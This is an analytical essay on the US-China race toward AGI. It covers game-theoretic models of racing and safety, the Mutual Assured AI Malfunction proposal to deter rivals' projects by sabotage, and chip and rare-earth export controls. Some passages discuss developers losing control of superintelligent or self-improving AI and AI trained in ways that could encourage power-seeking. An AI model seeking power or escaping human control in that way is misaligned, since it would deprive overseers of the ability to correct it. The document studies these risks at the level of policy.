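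The model assumes that both countries suffer the same harm, c, whether one or both accelerate, so a country that joins a race adds no danger. Racing is therefore the best reply to racing in this model, even if c stands for human extinction. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers created more risk than one. In the example, a country would do better to stay cautious while the other raced if joining the race added more than 18 to c. The model also assumes that the countries are equal and agree about the risks, although the United States is currently ahead and the two governments may judge the danger differently.

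### Why the threat of retaliation may fail

Countries that deal with each other for years can punish cheating. Suppose each earns 5 a year if both cooperate and 2 a year if neither does, while a country that cheats earns 7 for one year before the other finds out and stops cooperating for good. Let δ be the weight that a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Cheating does not pay if

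δ ≥ (7 − 5)/(7 − 2) = 0.4

Only a very short-sighted government would fail this test. But suppose one year of cheating could produce a technology that permanently weakened the other country, raising the payoff for cheating from 7 to 30. The threshold would then rise to (30 − 5)/(30 − 2), or about 0.89.

Even a patient government could fall short of that, because δ also includes the chance that the relationship will last. A government might discount the future by only 5% a year but believe there is a 10% chance each year that the agreement will collapse for other reasons. Its δ would be 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, which is easily enough for a prize of 7 but not quite enough for a prize of 30.

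Slow detection raises the threshold further, since the cheater collects the prize every year until the other country responds.

| Annual prize for cheating | Other country responds after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

All of these thresholds assume the victim can still retaliate. If a year of cheating made one country dominant, that country could keep collecting 30 every year, and cooperation would not be worthwhile for it, however much weight it gave the future. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* makes this objection to any use of the prisoner's dilemma for international politics, because the game assumes both players will still be there for the next round.

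Abraham and colleagues also extend their own game over many rounds, ending when one country builds AGI. In one version, any acceleration causes both countries to race from then on. If income along the way is the same at either pace, their condition for cooperation simplifies to

c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B)

where p is the chance that a round passes without AGI. With a 10% chance of AGI in each round, the right side of the earlier example falls from 18 to 1.8, so a shared cost of 10 easily sustains caution. If the chance of AGI in each round is above about 56%, the same cost is too low. A round here is roughly the time a country needs to notice that the other has accelerated and respond. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI approaches, and an agreement has a better chance if the countries make it early. It is harder still if faster development earns more money along the way, as seems likely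 when companies compete to sell the best model.

A second set of RAND games has bleaker results. In Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium of the first game is mutual sabotage. Each country does better by hindering its rival, whatever the rival does, so both end up poorer than if they had cooperated. Sabotage in this game is a way to gain on a rival, whereas some strategists propose threatening it to deter a bid for dominance.

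Root then adds "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that might come from AGI breakthroughs), followed by repeated play and the option of striking first. All three strengthen the incentives to compete. Wonder weapons have much the same effect as raising the prize from 7 to 30. Repeated play is more surprising, because repetition usually helps cooperation. One likely reason is that every round of the textbook game starts fresh, whereas a small loss of growth now could become a dangerous gap later.

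In Root's games, only shared risks make cooperation more likely. When the players must consider the accumulating dangers of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, they may find it worthwhile to work together to stop the spread of AGI. This might preserve a balance between the two countries while keeping AGI from everyone else.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out more precisely when shared danger is enough to make rivals hold back. In their model, two companies choose how fast to improve their AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate slower than full speed. Whenever the better of the two systems is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk of disaster is low, both companies race. If it is high, only restraint is stable, and at intermediate levels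 either outcome can last. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

Suppose, in the same model, that racing would increase both companies' profits by 10% a year, and that safety research advances at half the maximum speed of AI development. Limiting development to the pace of safety research would then reduce the companies' annual profit growth by five percentage points. If racing carried a constant disaster risk above 5% a year, both would do better by holding back together, although each might still race if it expected the other to. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company can build up a larger lead before its rival reacts.

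### Does a close race make accidents more likely?

A balance between the two countries could increase the risk of an accident if it made their race closer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. That team's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

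Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so if e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The second team stays back as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the highest safety level that the leader can afford is

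s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead reduces the chance to 40%. If the top two teams are equal, the winner takes no precautions at all.

This supports Aschenbrenner's argument that a secure American lead would leave room for care. But in the formula, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. A lead of 0.3 is completely safe if enmity is also 0.3. A larger lead would probably also increase enmity, because a country with more to fear from a winner will be more hostile to its success. If a lead grew from 0.3 to 0.4 but enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.5.

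Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their equations give these results:

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing about any team's capability | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Every team's capability | 42% |

A team that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. With five teams and full information, the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

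Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information, because their companies can respond to each other over time. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so learning about a rival gives them a reason to take risks but no chance to reward restraint. Governments can adjust their policies for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide while AGI is still some way off. Their model also weakens the link between parity and accidents. When the companies follow the restrained strategy, the leader eventually pauses and the follower catches up. Both then hold back if they are not too far ahead of safety. Parity is compatible with safety in this model, provided the danger is high enough to make a race unattractive.

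A national lead may also allow less caution than Armstrong's formula suggests, because American companies race against each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms put less into safety and more into speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though each expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Merging the American companies might help, but it would concentrate power even further.

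*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three causes of racing: competition for the prize, harm that falls on others, and discounting of the future. A secure lead would reduce the competition, but an impatient leader could still move too fast.

States could face the same trap as the firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which two countries race for AGI despite expecting a net loss, because each expects to lose more by coming second. Voluntary pauses probably won't work in that situation because they don't change the payoffs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed intolerable.

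### The case that racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against an American race to superintelligence using the assumptions usually made to support one. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

If so, an American project would threaten China's survival, and China would have reason to attack it before it was finished. China would hold back only if it did not understand the stakes, did not know how close the project was to completion, or thought it could still win. But China would not be racing if it did not understand the stakes, and huge data centres are hard to hide. If China thought it could still win, the race would have to be so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

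A project that survived this danger would still have to keep its AI under control. To overpower every other military and AI system, a superintelligence would probably have to improve extremely quickly, leaving its developers little time to learn how to control it. If they did control it, the few people in charge would also have a decisive advantage over other Americans, and the race might destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

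Because of these dangers, Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table gives these payoffs only if it lists the second player's number first.) With these numbers, restraint is the better choice if the other country is at least 11% likely to hold back too. This fits their claim that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

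The figure is low because they think winning is worth little. If racing alone brought 9 instead of 2, each country would need a 50% chance that the other was holding back before holding back itself. Above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Someone who expects an American victory to be safe and lasting, as Aschenbrenner does, would put the value of racing alone well above 10.

In another example, which shows why a rational government might race, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of a fatal loss of control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. A government that cared only about survival would build it. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building it to below 10%.

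The prize may also be smaller than racers expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning would let a country dominate the losers completely, and conclude that racing is in nobody's interest. Their argument complements Katzke and Futerman's, which is that a race invites an attack if victory would be decisive. If victory would not be decisive, there is less reason to accept the risks of racing. A country might still race for a large advantage short of dominance, since this could be valuable without provoking a war. Neither paper rules this out, and it is probably closer to what most officials have in mind.

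### Could a faster race be a safer one?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House volume, argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when neither country knows what the other can do or intends. States in that position tend to assume the worst, and may strike early rather than risk falling behind. A quicker transition would shorten this period. Kreps also expects AGI to help, for example by modelling how a blockade or sanctions might escalate, so that leaders misread each other less often.

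Kreps's argument requires transparency as well as speed. Governments would need to see signs of each other's progress, such as test results and the amount of compute in use, though not the models themselves. Kreps acknowledges that this creates a prisoner's dilemma of its own, because a country that is open while its rival is secretive puts itself at a disadvantage. China might decide that secrecy is an advantage worth keeping. Secrecy also becomes more valuable as the race gets faster and closer, which makes it hard to achieve both the speed and the transparency that Kreps wants.

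Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed is itself a danger. He writes that outside testers now often get days or weeks to examine a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months. Better testing methods explain some of the change, but he attributes part of it to competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do, which is the behaviour Armstrong's model predicts.

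Kreps's main historical example fits her argument poorly. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But the atomic bomb existed throughout that period and did not end the uncertainty, because each side still had to guess how many weapons the other had and when it would use them.

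## Deterring a bid for dominance by threatening sabotage

A country that expects to lose the race to superintelligence could threaten to sabotage its rival's project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, based a strategy on this threat in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Unlike the mutual sabotage in Root's games, the threat is meant to make both countries hold back.

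### The threat and the steps meant to keep it stable

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence puts every country at risk if the rival loses control of the system, and may give the rival weapons that nobody can resist if it keeps control. They therefore expect other states to disable the project while they still can. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics of the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that promises would not help. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

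They worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. This could start an intelligence explosion and turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Developers also seem most likely to lose control at this stage, because people would oversee very little of the work.

Hendrycks and Khoja find the threat believable because frontier AI is easy to disrupt. It needs data centres that cost billions of dollars and are hard to build underground because they give off so much heat. Most AI companies have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

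A state would begin by spying on its rival's projects. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could move on to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort to physical strikes on data centres. Each step would show that the state was serious and leave time to negotiate before the next. Hendrycks and Khoja, along with AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), describe several measures meant to keep this from getting out of hand:

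- Governments would explain how they might escalate and which interests they would be defending.
- They would keep discussing which kinds of AI project they considered threatening.
- Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.
- Neither country would protect its data centres so heavily that it seemed to be preparing a bid for dominance.
- Each would let the other verify what its data centres were doing, eventually with the help of AI inspectors and checks on where chips are.

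The Cold War comparison only goes so far, because mutual assured destruction depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for how large a prize would have to be to justify a nuclear first strike:

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance of destroying all of the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if that fails, and I is the cost of attacking. If D is 100, I is 10 and π is 50%, the prize must be worth at least 120 to justify an attack. If π is only 10%, the prize must be worth at least 1,000. Weapons that can survive an attack keep π low, which makes waiting safe.

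The paper argues that waiting is unsafe in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and leave it unable to retaliate. MAIM is meant to solve this by having the side that is behind threaten sabotage earlier, while it can still carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison leaves out the important fact that the United States and China, unlike Iran, have nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

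### Why a declining state might attack now

States have often gone to war because they expected to be weaker later. Fearon, in his 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War*, and Powell, in later work, traced this to the rising state's inability to make a credible promise. It would like to buy off its rival by promising it a good share of future gains, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise.

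A simple example shows how this works. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, such as influence over a region. The declining state values each period at 0.9 of the one before. If it fights now, it will win half the prize from then on but lose 0.1 a period to the fighting, so war is worth

(0.5 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 4

Suppose that by next period it could win only 0.2 of the prize in a war. War would then be worth (0.2 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9), or 1, and the rising state would have no reason to offer it more than that. The best it can hope for from peace is the whole prize now, followed by this poor future:

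1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

This is less than the 4 it would get by attacking, so the declining state attacks. Both states would have done better if the rising state could have guaranteed its rival 0.4 a period forever, which is also worth 4 and avoids the damage from fighting. But after one period the rising state could cut that amount to 0.1, and its rival would have to accept.

If the declining state's prospects fall only to 0.47, war next period is still worth 3.7. Peace can then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.7, or 4.33, so the state has no need to attack.

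A more destructive war also changes the result. If fighting costs 0.45 a period, war now is worth only 0.5. The state would gain nothing by fighting next period, so it might get nothing from then on. But even one good period of peace is worth up to 1.

| Share it could win next period | Cost of war per period | Value of war now | Most that peace could be worth | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
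| 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 | 1.9 | Yes |
| 0.47 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.33 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | No |

In this example, a cost above 0.4 prevents an attack however far the state expects to fall. Nuclear weapons presumably raise the cost of all-out war well above that. MAIM depends on sabotage having a much lower cost than war, and on that cost staying low after the victim responds. Sabotage also achieves less than war does in the model, because it delays the rival without settling who gets what.

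### Can a threat stop an economy from growing?

Economic dominance is harder to deter than a sudden bid for superintelligence, because it can arrive in small steps. If the declining state's prospects fall by 0.03 every period, they drop from 0.5 to 0.2 in ten periods. The state would have attacked to prevent a single drop of that size. But at each of the ten steps it prefers some peaceful deal to war, so it ends up just as weak without having attacked.

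The same model gives a rough estimate of how fast a rival would have to grow to provoke an attack. Suppose that what each country could win in a war matches its share of their combined output, and that each period in the model lasts a year. A country would then attack a rival with an equally large economy if the rival was about to outgrow it by more than about 31% in a single year. Even a hundredfold lead, the extreme outcome in Sytsma's simulations, would require a difference in growth of only about 26% a year if it built up steadily over 20 years, so a country could fall to a hundredth of its rival's size without having reason to attack in any year.

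The peaceful deals require large concessions from the rising state, though. With a drop of 0.03, it must let its rival have 67% of the prize in the first period, and in the hundredfold case it must give up about 92% in the first year. If it offered only the half that its rival already had, peace would be worth less than 4 and even the small drop would lead to war. A threat might therefore win the declining state a share of the gains without stopping the growth.

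A declining state can bargain over growth by threatening to attack only if war would do little enough damage to make the threat credible. If war does 0.45 in damage each period, a state facing a drop of 0.03 would accept as little as 32% of the prize rather than fight. It already has half, so the threat gains it nothing. The destructiveness that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other also makes it hard for them to use the threat of attack to bargain over growth.

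In the Perry World House volume, Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. If China thought an American project was about to end its independence, it might accept a very high risk. Its position would be much weaker if its reason for threatening American data centres were only that the US economy was growing too fast. The United States would be defending its own territory and prosperity, and other countries that traded with it would probably take its side.

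Fearon also doubts that a nuclear-armed country needs to stop its rival from growing, and like Winter-Levy he gives the example of North Korea. By this logic, China could survive as an independent state beside a far larger American economy. But it could still lose markets, allies and influence to the United States. Nuclear threats are a poor defence against such losses, because no single one is worth a nuclear war.

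*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* similarly concludes that preventive war is hard to imagine without a visible intelligence explosion. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might do the same.

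Explosive economic growth could be another exception. If robots and factories doubled every year in one country but not in the other, the model implies that the shift would be fast enough to justify an attack. Davidson's description of how a country might outgrow the rest of the world also includes acts whose timing rivals could identify, such as bans on selling robots and AI services abroad. But a strike on a data centre is far out of proportion to an export ban, and a rival could more believably threaten trade restrictions of its own.

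### Where a red line could lie

A government can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance only if it can recognise one. In 2023, Yudkowsky called for an international halt to frontier AI development and said participating countries should be willing to enforce it with airstrikes. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute where he works, such threats depend on other states being able to detect a certain level of AI progress and stop it early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems.

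| Possible red line | What a rival could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | Large data centres, electricity use, some chip purchases | Better software gets more from the same chips |
| Fully automated AI research | Little without spies or inspections | AI takes over the work gradually |
| Share of output | Published economic statistics | Growth is lawful, and no event marks the threshold |

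**Compute** is the easiest of these to see, because the biggest data centres are enormous. But a limit on compute would soon lose its meaning. If software efficiency doubles every six months, as Sytsma assumed from recent trends, a developer that stayed under a fixed limit for two years could then do what would have taken 16 times as much compute at the start. A country could also approach the limit gradually, leaving its rival without an obvious moment to act.

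Chips are hard to count as well. Epoch AI's estimate of how many had been smuggled into China has too wide a range to be a good basis for an attack. AI Frontiers gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. It is just as possible to underestimate China's progress. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials because its developers had relied more on better algorithms than on the large data centres that observers were watching.

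**Automated AI research** is the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja prefer. It is closer to the real danger, because an intelligence explosion could begin there. They distinguish fully autonomous research from the AI-assisted research that companies already do, but the boundary may be blurred in practice. AI coding agents are already crucial to AI engineering, and a company could go from automating half of its research to nearly all of it with no clear starting date for the recursion. To tell whether the company had crossed the line, an outsider would need to know whether people or AI systems were making the decisions inside it.

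A rival might also have too little time to respond. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's critique that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that if this red line turned out to be too late, the same inspections could support an earlier one. That is reasonable if the inspections already exist, but neither country has agreed to them.

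Without inspections, governments would have to rely on spies. AI Frontiers argues that China can probably spy on American AI companies more easily than the United States can on Chinese ones, because China is a closed society and its leading firms have close ties to the state. Spying can also make the rivalry worse. An agent who enters a laboratory to assess its progress can also steal its methods, and the victim can't easily tell which was the aim. Each government might spread false information to make itself look further behind than it is. If both feared missing a breakthrough, each might attack on weak evidence because it expected the other to attack first.

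**A share of output** would address economic dominance directly, but it is the least practical red line. If China announced that it would not tolerate an American economy twice the size of its own, the two governments would first have to agree on how to measure output. At market exchange rates, a fall in the yuan alone could push the American economy over the line. It would also be unclear what to attack, because much of the extra output would come from factories, hospitals and offices. Destroying a data centre would not remove the robots that its AI had already helped to build.

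Hendrycks and Khoja reply that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no country has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives another example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but the uncertainty makes it more careful.

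These examples show that a vague threat can deter a hostile act. A cyberattack or an incursion is plainly hostile even when nobody has said how severe it must be to provoke retaliation. Governments might come to see automated research as hostile too if they became frightened enough of it, but they almost certainly won't see economic growth that way.

### Would China attack, and would the United States back down?

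Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue both that states will behave this way by default and that governments should make the arrangement more stable. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates these claims and breaks the prediction into three parts, assuming that the United States is ahead:

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | about 70% |
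| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The probabilities are Delaney's personal judgments. Raising each by ten points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten points would give 15%. Six months is a meaningful delay because it is close to the average Chinese lag of seven months.

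Under the first premise, Delaney counts China as almost powerless only if the Communist Party has fallen or China is no longer a great power. An American economy three times the size of China's would not obviously cause either, so the 25% estimate applies to a bid for superintelligence, and the figure for gradual economic dominance should be much lower. Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might not see a reason to attack until it was too late.

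China may also have a better option than sabotage. In the Perry World House volume, Mueller suggests that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting to copy it and put it to better use. It would then want American projects to keep running so that it could spy on them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney, Wildeford points out that the two countries are only months apart and questions whether either could get far enough ahead to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn those months into a decisive gap. Delaney adds that China might lack the compute to compete even if it stole the best models.

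The third premise depends on American politics. Delaney expects most Americans to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, which favours a settlement. But politicians might see backing down as weakness, or assume that China was bluffing, since little action followed many of its past "final warnings". China would also have to slow its own AI development. If it sabotaged American projects while continuing to race, Washington would see the sabotage as an attempt to win and would probably retaliate.

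Mueller writes that a state that already had AGI might attack its rivals to keep its advantage. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* considers two motives for attack, securing the benefits of AGI and denying them to others. A doctrine that made attacks on AI projects seem normal could therefore help a country preserve its dominance.

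### Is losing the project enough of a punishment?

Shortly after MAIM appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, that the threat might not deter anyone. A country that gives in has to abandon its superintelligence project, which is about the same loss it would suffer if it kept racing and was sabotaged. Racing at least offers some chance of success.

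Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 points to a country, giving up is worth nothing, and sabotage would stop the project 90% of the time. Racing is still worth 10 points on average. To deter it, successful sabotage would have to do more than 11 points of damage beyond stopping the project. More damaging sabotage would be a better deterrent but also more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it does not stop a determined racer. The racer would have to spend heavily on protection, and a threat aimed at recursion could push it towards less dangerous methods. The second point is their best reply, because it gives the racer an alternative it may prefer. If a slower project without recursion were worth 20, the country would prefer it to a race worth 10, and no additional damage would be needed to deter it. The threat therefore works best when the other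 country can still build plenty of valuable AI.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats and extends the RAND criticism. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before an attack might also be able to prevent it. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven, so there would be no obvious moment to strike. The two governments would constantly watch each other for a danger they could not define, a situation the RAND commentary called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

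In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, since governments would be tempted to attack on poor information with or without a named policy. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", saying that this better describes a bid for total dominance. They have a point about the underlying danger, but an official doctrine would also lead each government to prepare attacks and expect them, and those preparations could themselves cause alarm. Whether MAIM makes war less likely depends on how much of the proposed communication and inspection takes place.

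### What happens when the projects are better protected?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that sabotage may get harder as AI becomes more valuable. Governments would guard the most important projects, and AI systems could find and fix the software flaws that attackers rely on. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, the only threat left would be a missile strike. In their example, a government fires on a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a dangerous system there, which risks nuclear war.

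This would remove the lower steps of escalation that were supposed to give the two sides time to negotiate. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can monitor a project and stop it without missiles. But weak security would also help other countries and criminals steal dangerous models, and make copying easier.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead recommend that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that attacking is not worthwhile. Mazarr agrees, and argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. He argues that peace lasted because neither side could gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on both sides being able to gain by doing so.

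Resilience seems the safer choice if China does not think it is about to lose everything. If it does think so, a well-protected American project could look like the bid for dominance it fears, and Beijing might attack before the protection was complete. Resilience also does nothing to preserve a balance, since protecting the leader's data centres also protects its lead. The United States would therefore have to reassure China convincingly about how it would use that lead.

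Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect any deterrence to be temporary. Better algorithms and chips would keep spreading while the big projects were on hold, and a developer might eventually be able to pass the old frontier without a huge data centre. The delay could still be valuable if safety researchers used it well. But each government might spend the time training AI to police and resist its rival, which could encourage the power-seeking behaviour that safety researchers fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reach a verdict on MAIM, partly because racing to AGI also raises the risk of nuclear war.

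### The growth that sabotage would destroy

A successful threat destroys nothing directly, but it can still cost a lot in lost growth. The table uses the earlier round figures of $30 trillion for the American economy and $20 trillion for China's. In the last row, repeated sabotage prevents AI from adding much to growth in either country.

| Annual growth: US, China | US output after 20 years | China's output after 20 years | Combined | Ratio |
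|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, 4% (the American lead widens) | $140 trillion | $44 trillion | $184 trillion | 3.2 |
| 8%, 7% (the gains spread) | $140 trillion | $77 trillion | $217 trillion | 1.8 |
| 2%, 3.7% (sabotage stops the gains) | $45 trillion | $41 trillion | $86 trillion | 1.1 |

Sabotage keeps the two economies nearly equal, but their combined output is less than half what it would be in either of the other cases. If AI would have raised American growth from 2% to 8%, even a six-month delay would leave output nearly $1 trillion lower in the following year, and the economy would stay behind its previous path. These figures exclude the damage from the attacks, the cost of protecting data centres and the chance of a war.

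Hendrycks and Khoja would object that they want to stop only the most dangerous projects, not AI in general. The economic loss would then depend on how much growth requires the forbidden systems. Hospitals and factories could still adopt existing models, and if that produced most of the gains, the loss would be small. If explosive growth required fully automated research, the red line would rule out most of that growth. If Acemoglu is right that AI will add no more than 1.6% to American GDP in ten years, sabotage would sacrifice little, but there would also be no economic dominance to prevent.

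Compared with a future in which the American lead widens, sabotage would cost China less than $3 trillion of annual output after 20 years and the United States about $95 trillion. In Grieco's formula, where k is how much a country minds falling behind, China would prefer sabotage if k was above about 0.03, which means it would hardly have to care about American gains at all. But if the gains spread and China could expect an economy of $77 trillion, k would have to be above about 0.6. The United States could make sabotage much less attractive to Beijing by letting China share in the growth, even though the American economy would still be almost twice as large.

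## Chips, rare earths and export controls as economic leverage

A government can stop an export one day and allow it again the next, without killing anybody, so threatening to cut off trade is more believable than threatening to strike a data centre. The United States and China can both make such threats. American companies and their suppliers in allied countries make the best AI chips and the machines that produce them. China dominates the supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in motors, robots and missiles.

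### What each country could withhold

An AI chip depends on several companies that China can't easily replace. Nvidia or AMD designs it, TSMC makes it, and SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the fast memory that sits beside it. Only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines needed for the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has never let it sell them to China. Chinese chipmakers instead use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips.

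Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The Chinese government wanted working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. ASML needed almost two decades to go from a prototype to commercial production. Losing access to foreign chips does little damage at first, because the chips already in data centres keep running for years, but the harm grows as rivals add newer ones.

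Manufacturers feel a shortage of magnets much sooner. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and it makes most of the magnets too. When Beijing began requiring export licences in April 2025, carmakers had only small stocks of magnets. Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week that May because it could not get enough of them.

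Other countries have rare earth ores, but few have the plants to separate the metals. China held back exports to Japan in 2010 during a territorial dispute, and Japan responded by paying for mining and refining in Australia and Malaysia. China's share of Japan's rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60%, but that took more than a decade. MP Materials, an American company with Pentagon backing, plans to reach a capacity of 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, and its largest factory is due to start up in 2028. If a humanoid robot needs about 3 kg of magnets, that would be enough for about three million robots a year if none went to cars or weapons. A country that wanted to multiply its robots as fast as Davidson imagines would need far more magnets.

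China's threat therefore works best in a crisis that lasts months, and the American threat works best in a rivalry that lasts years.

### From the first chip rules to the truce of 2025

In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips to China (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The rule covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China a version of its chip with the same computing speed but slower connections.

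A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap by limiting total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 does about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, far above the main limit of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of about 2,400. It was weak at training models, but its plentiful fast memory made it good at running them.

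On 2 December 2024, BIS also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China. China responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Makers of chips, optical fibre and weapons use these materials.

In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It also stopped sales of the H20 chip to China in April, then let them resume three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

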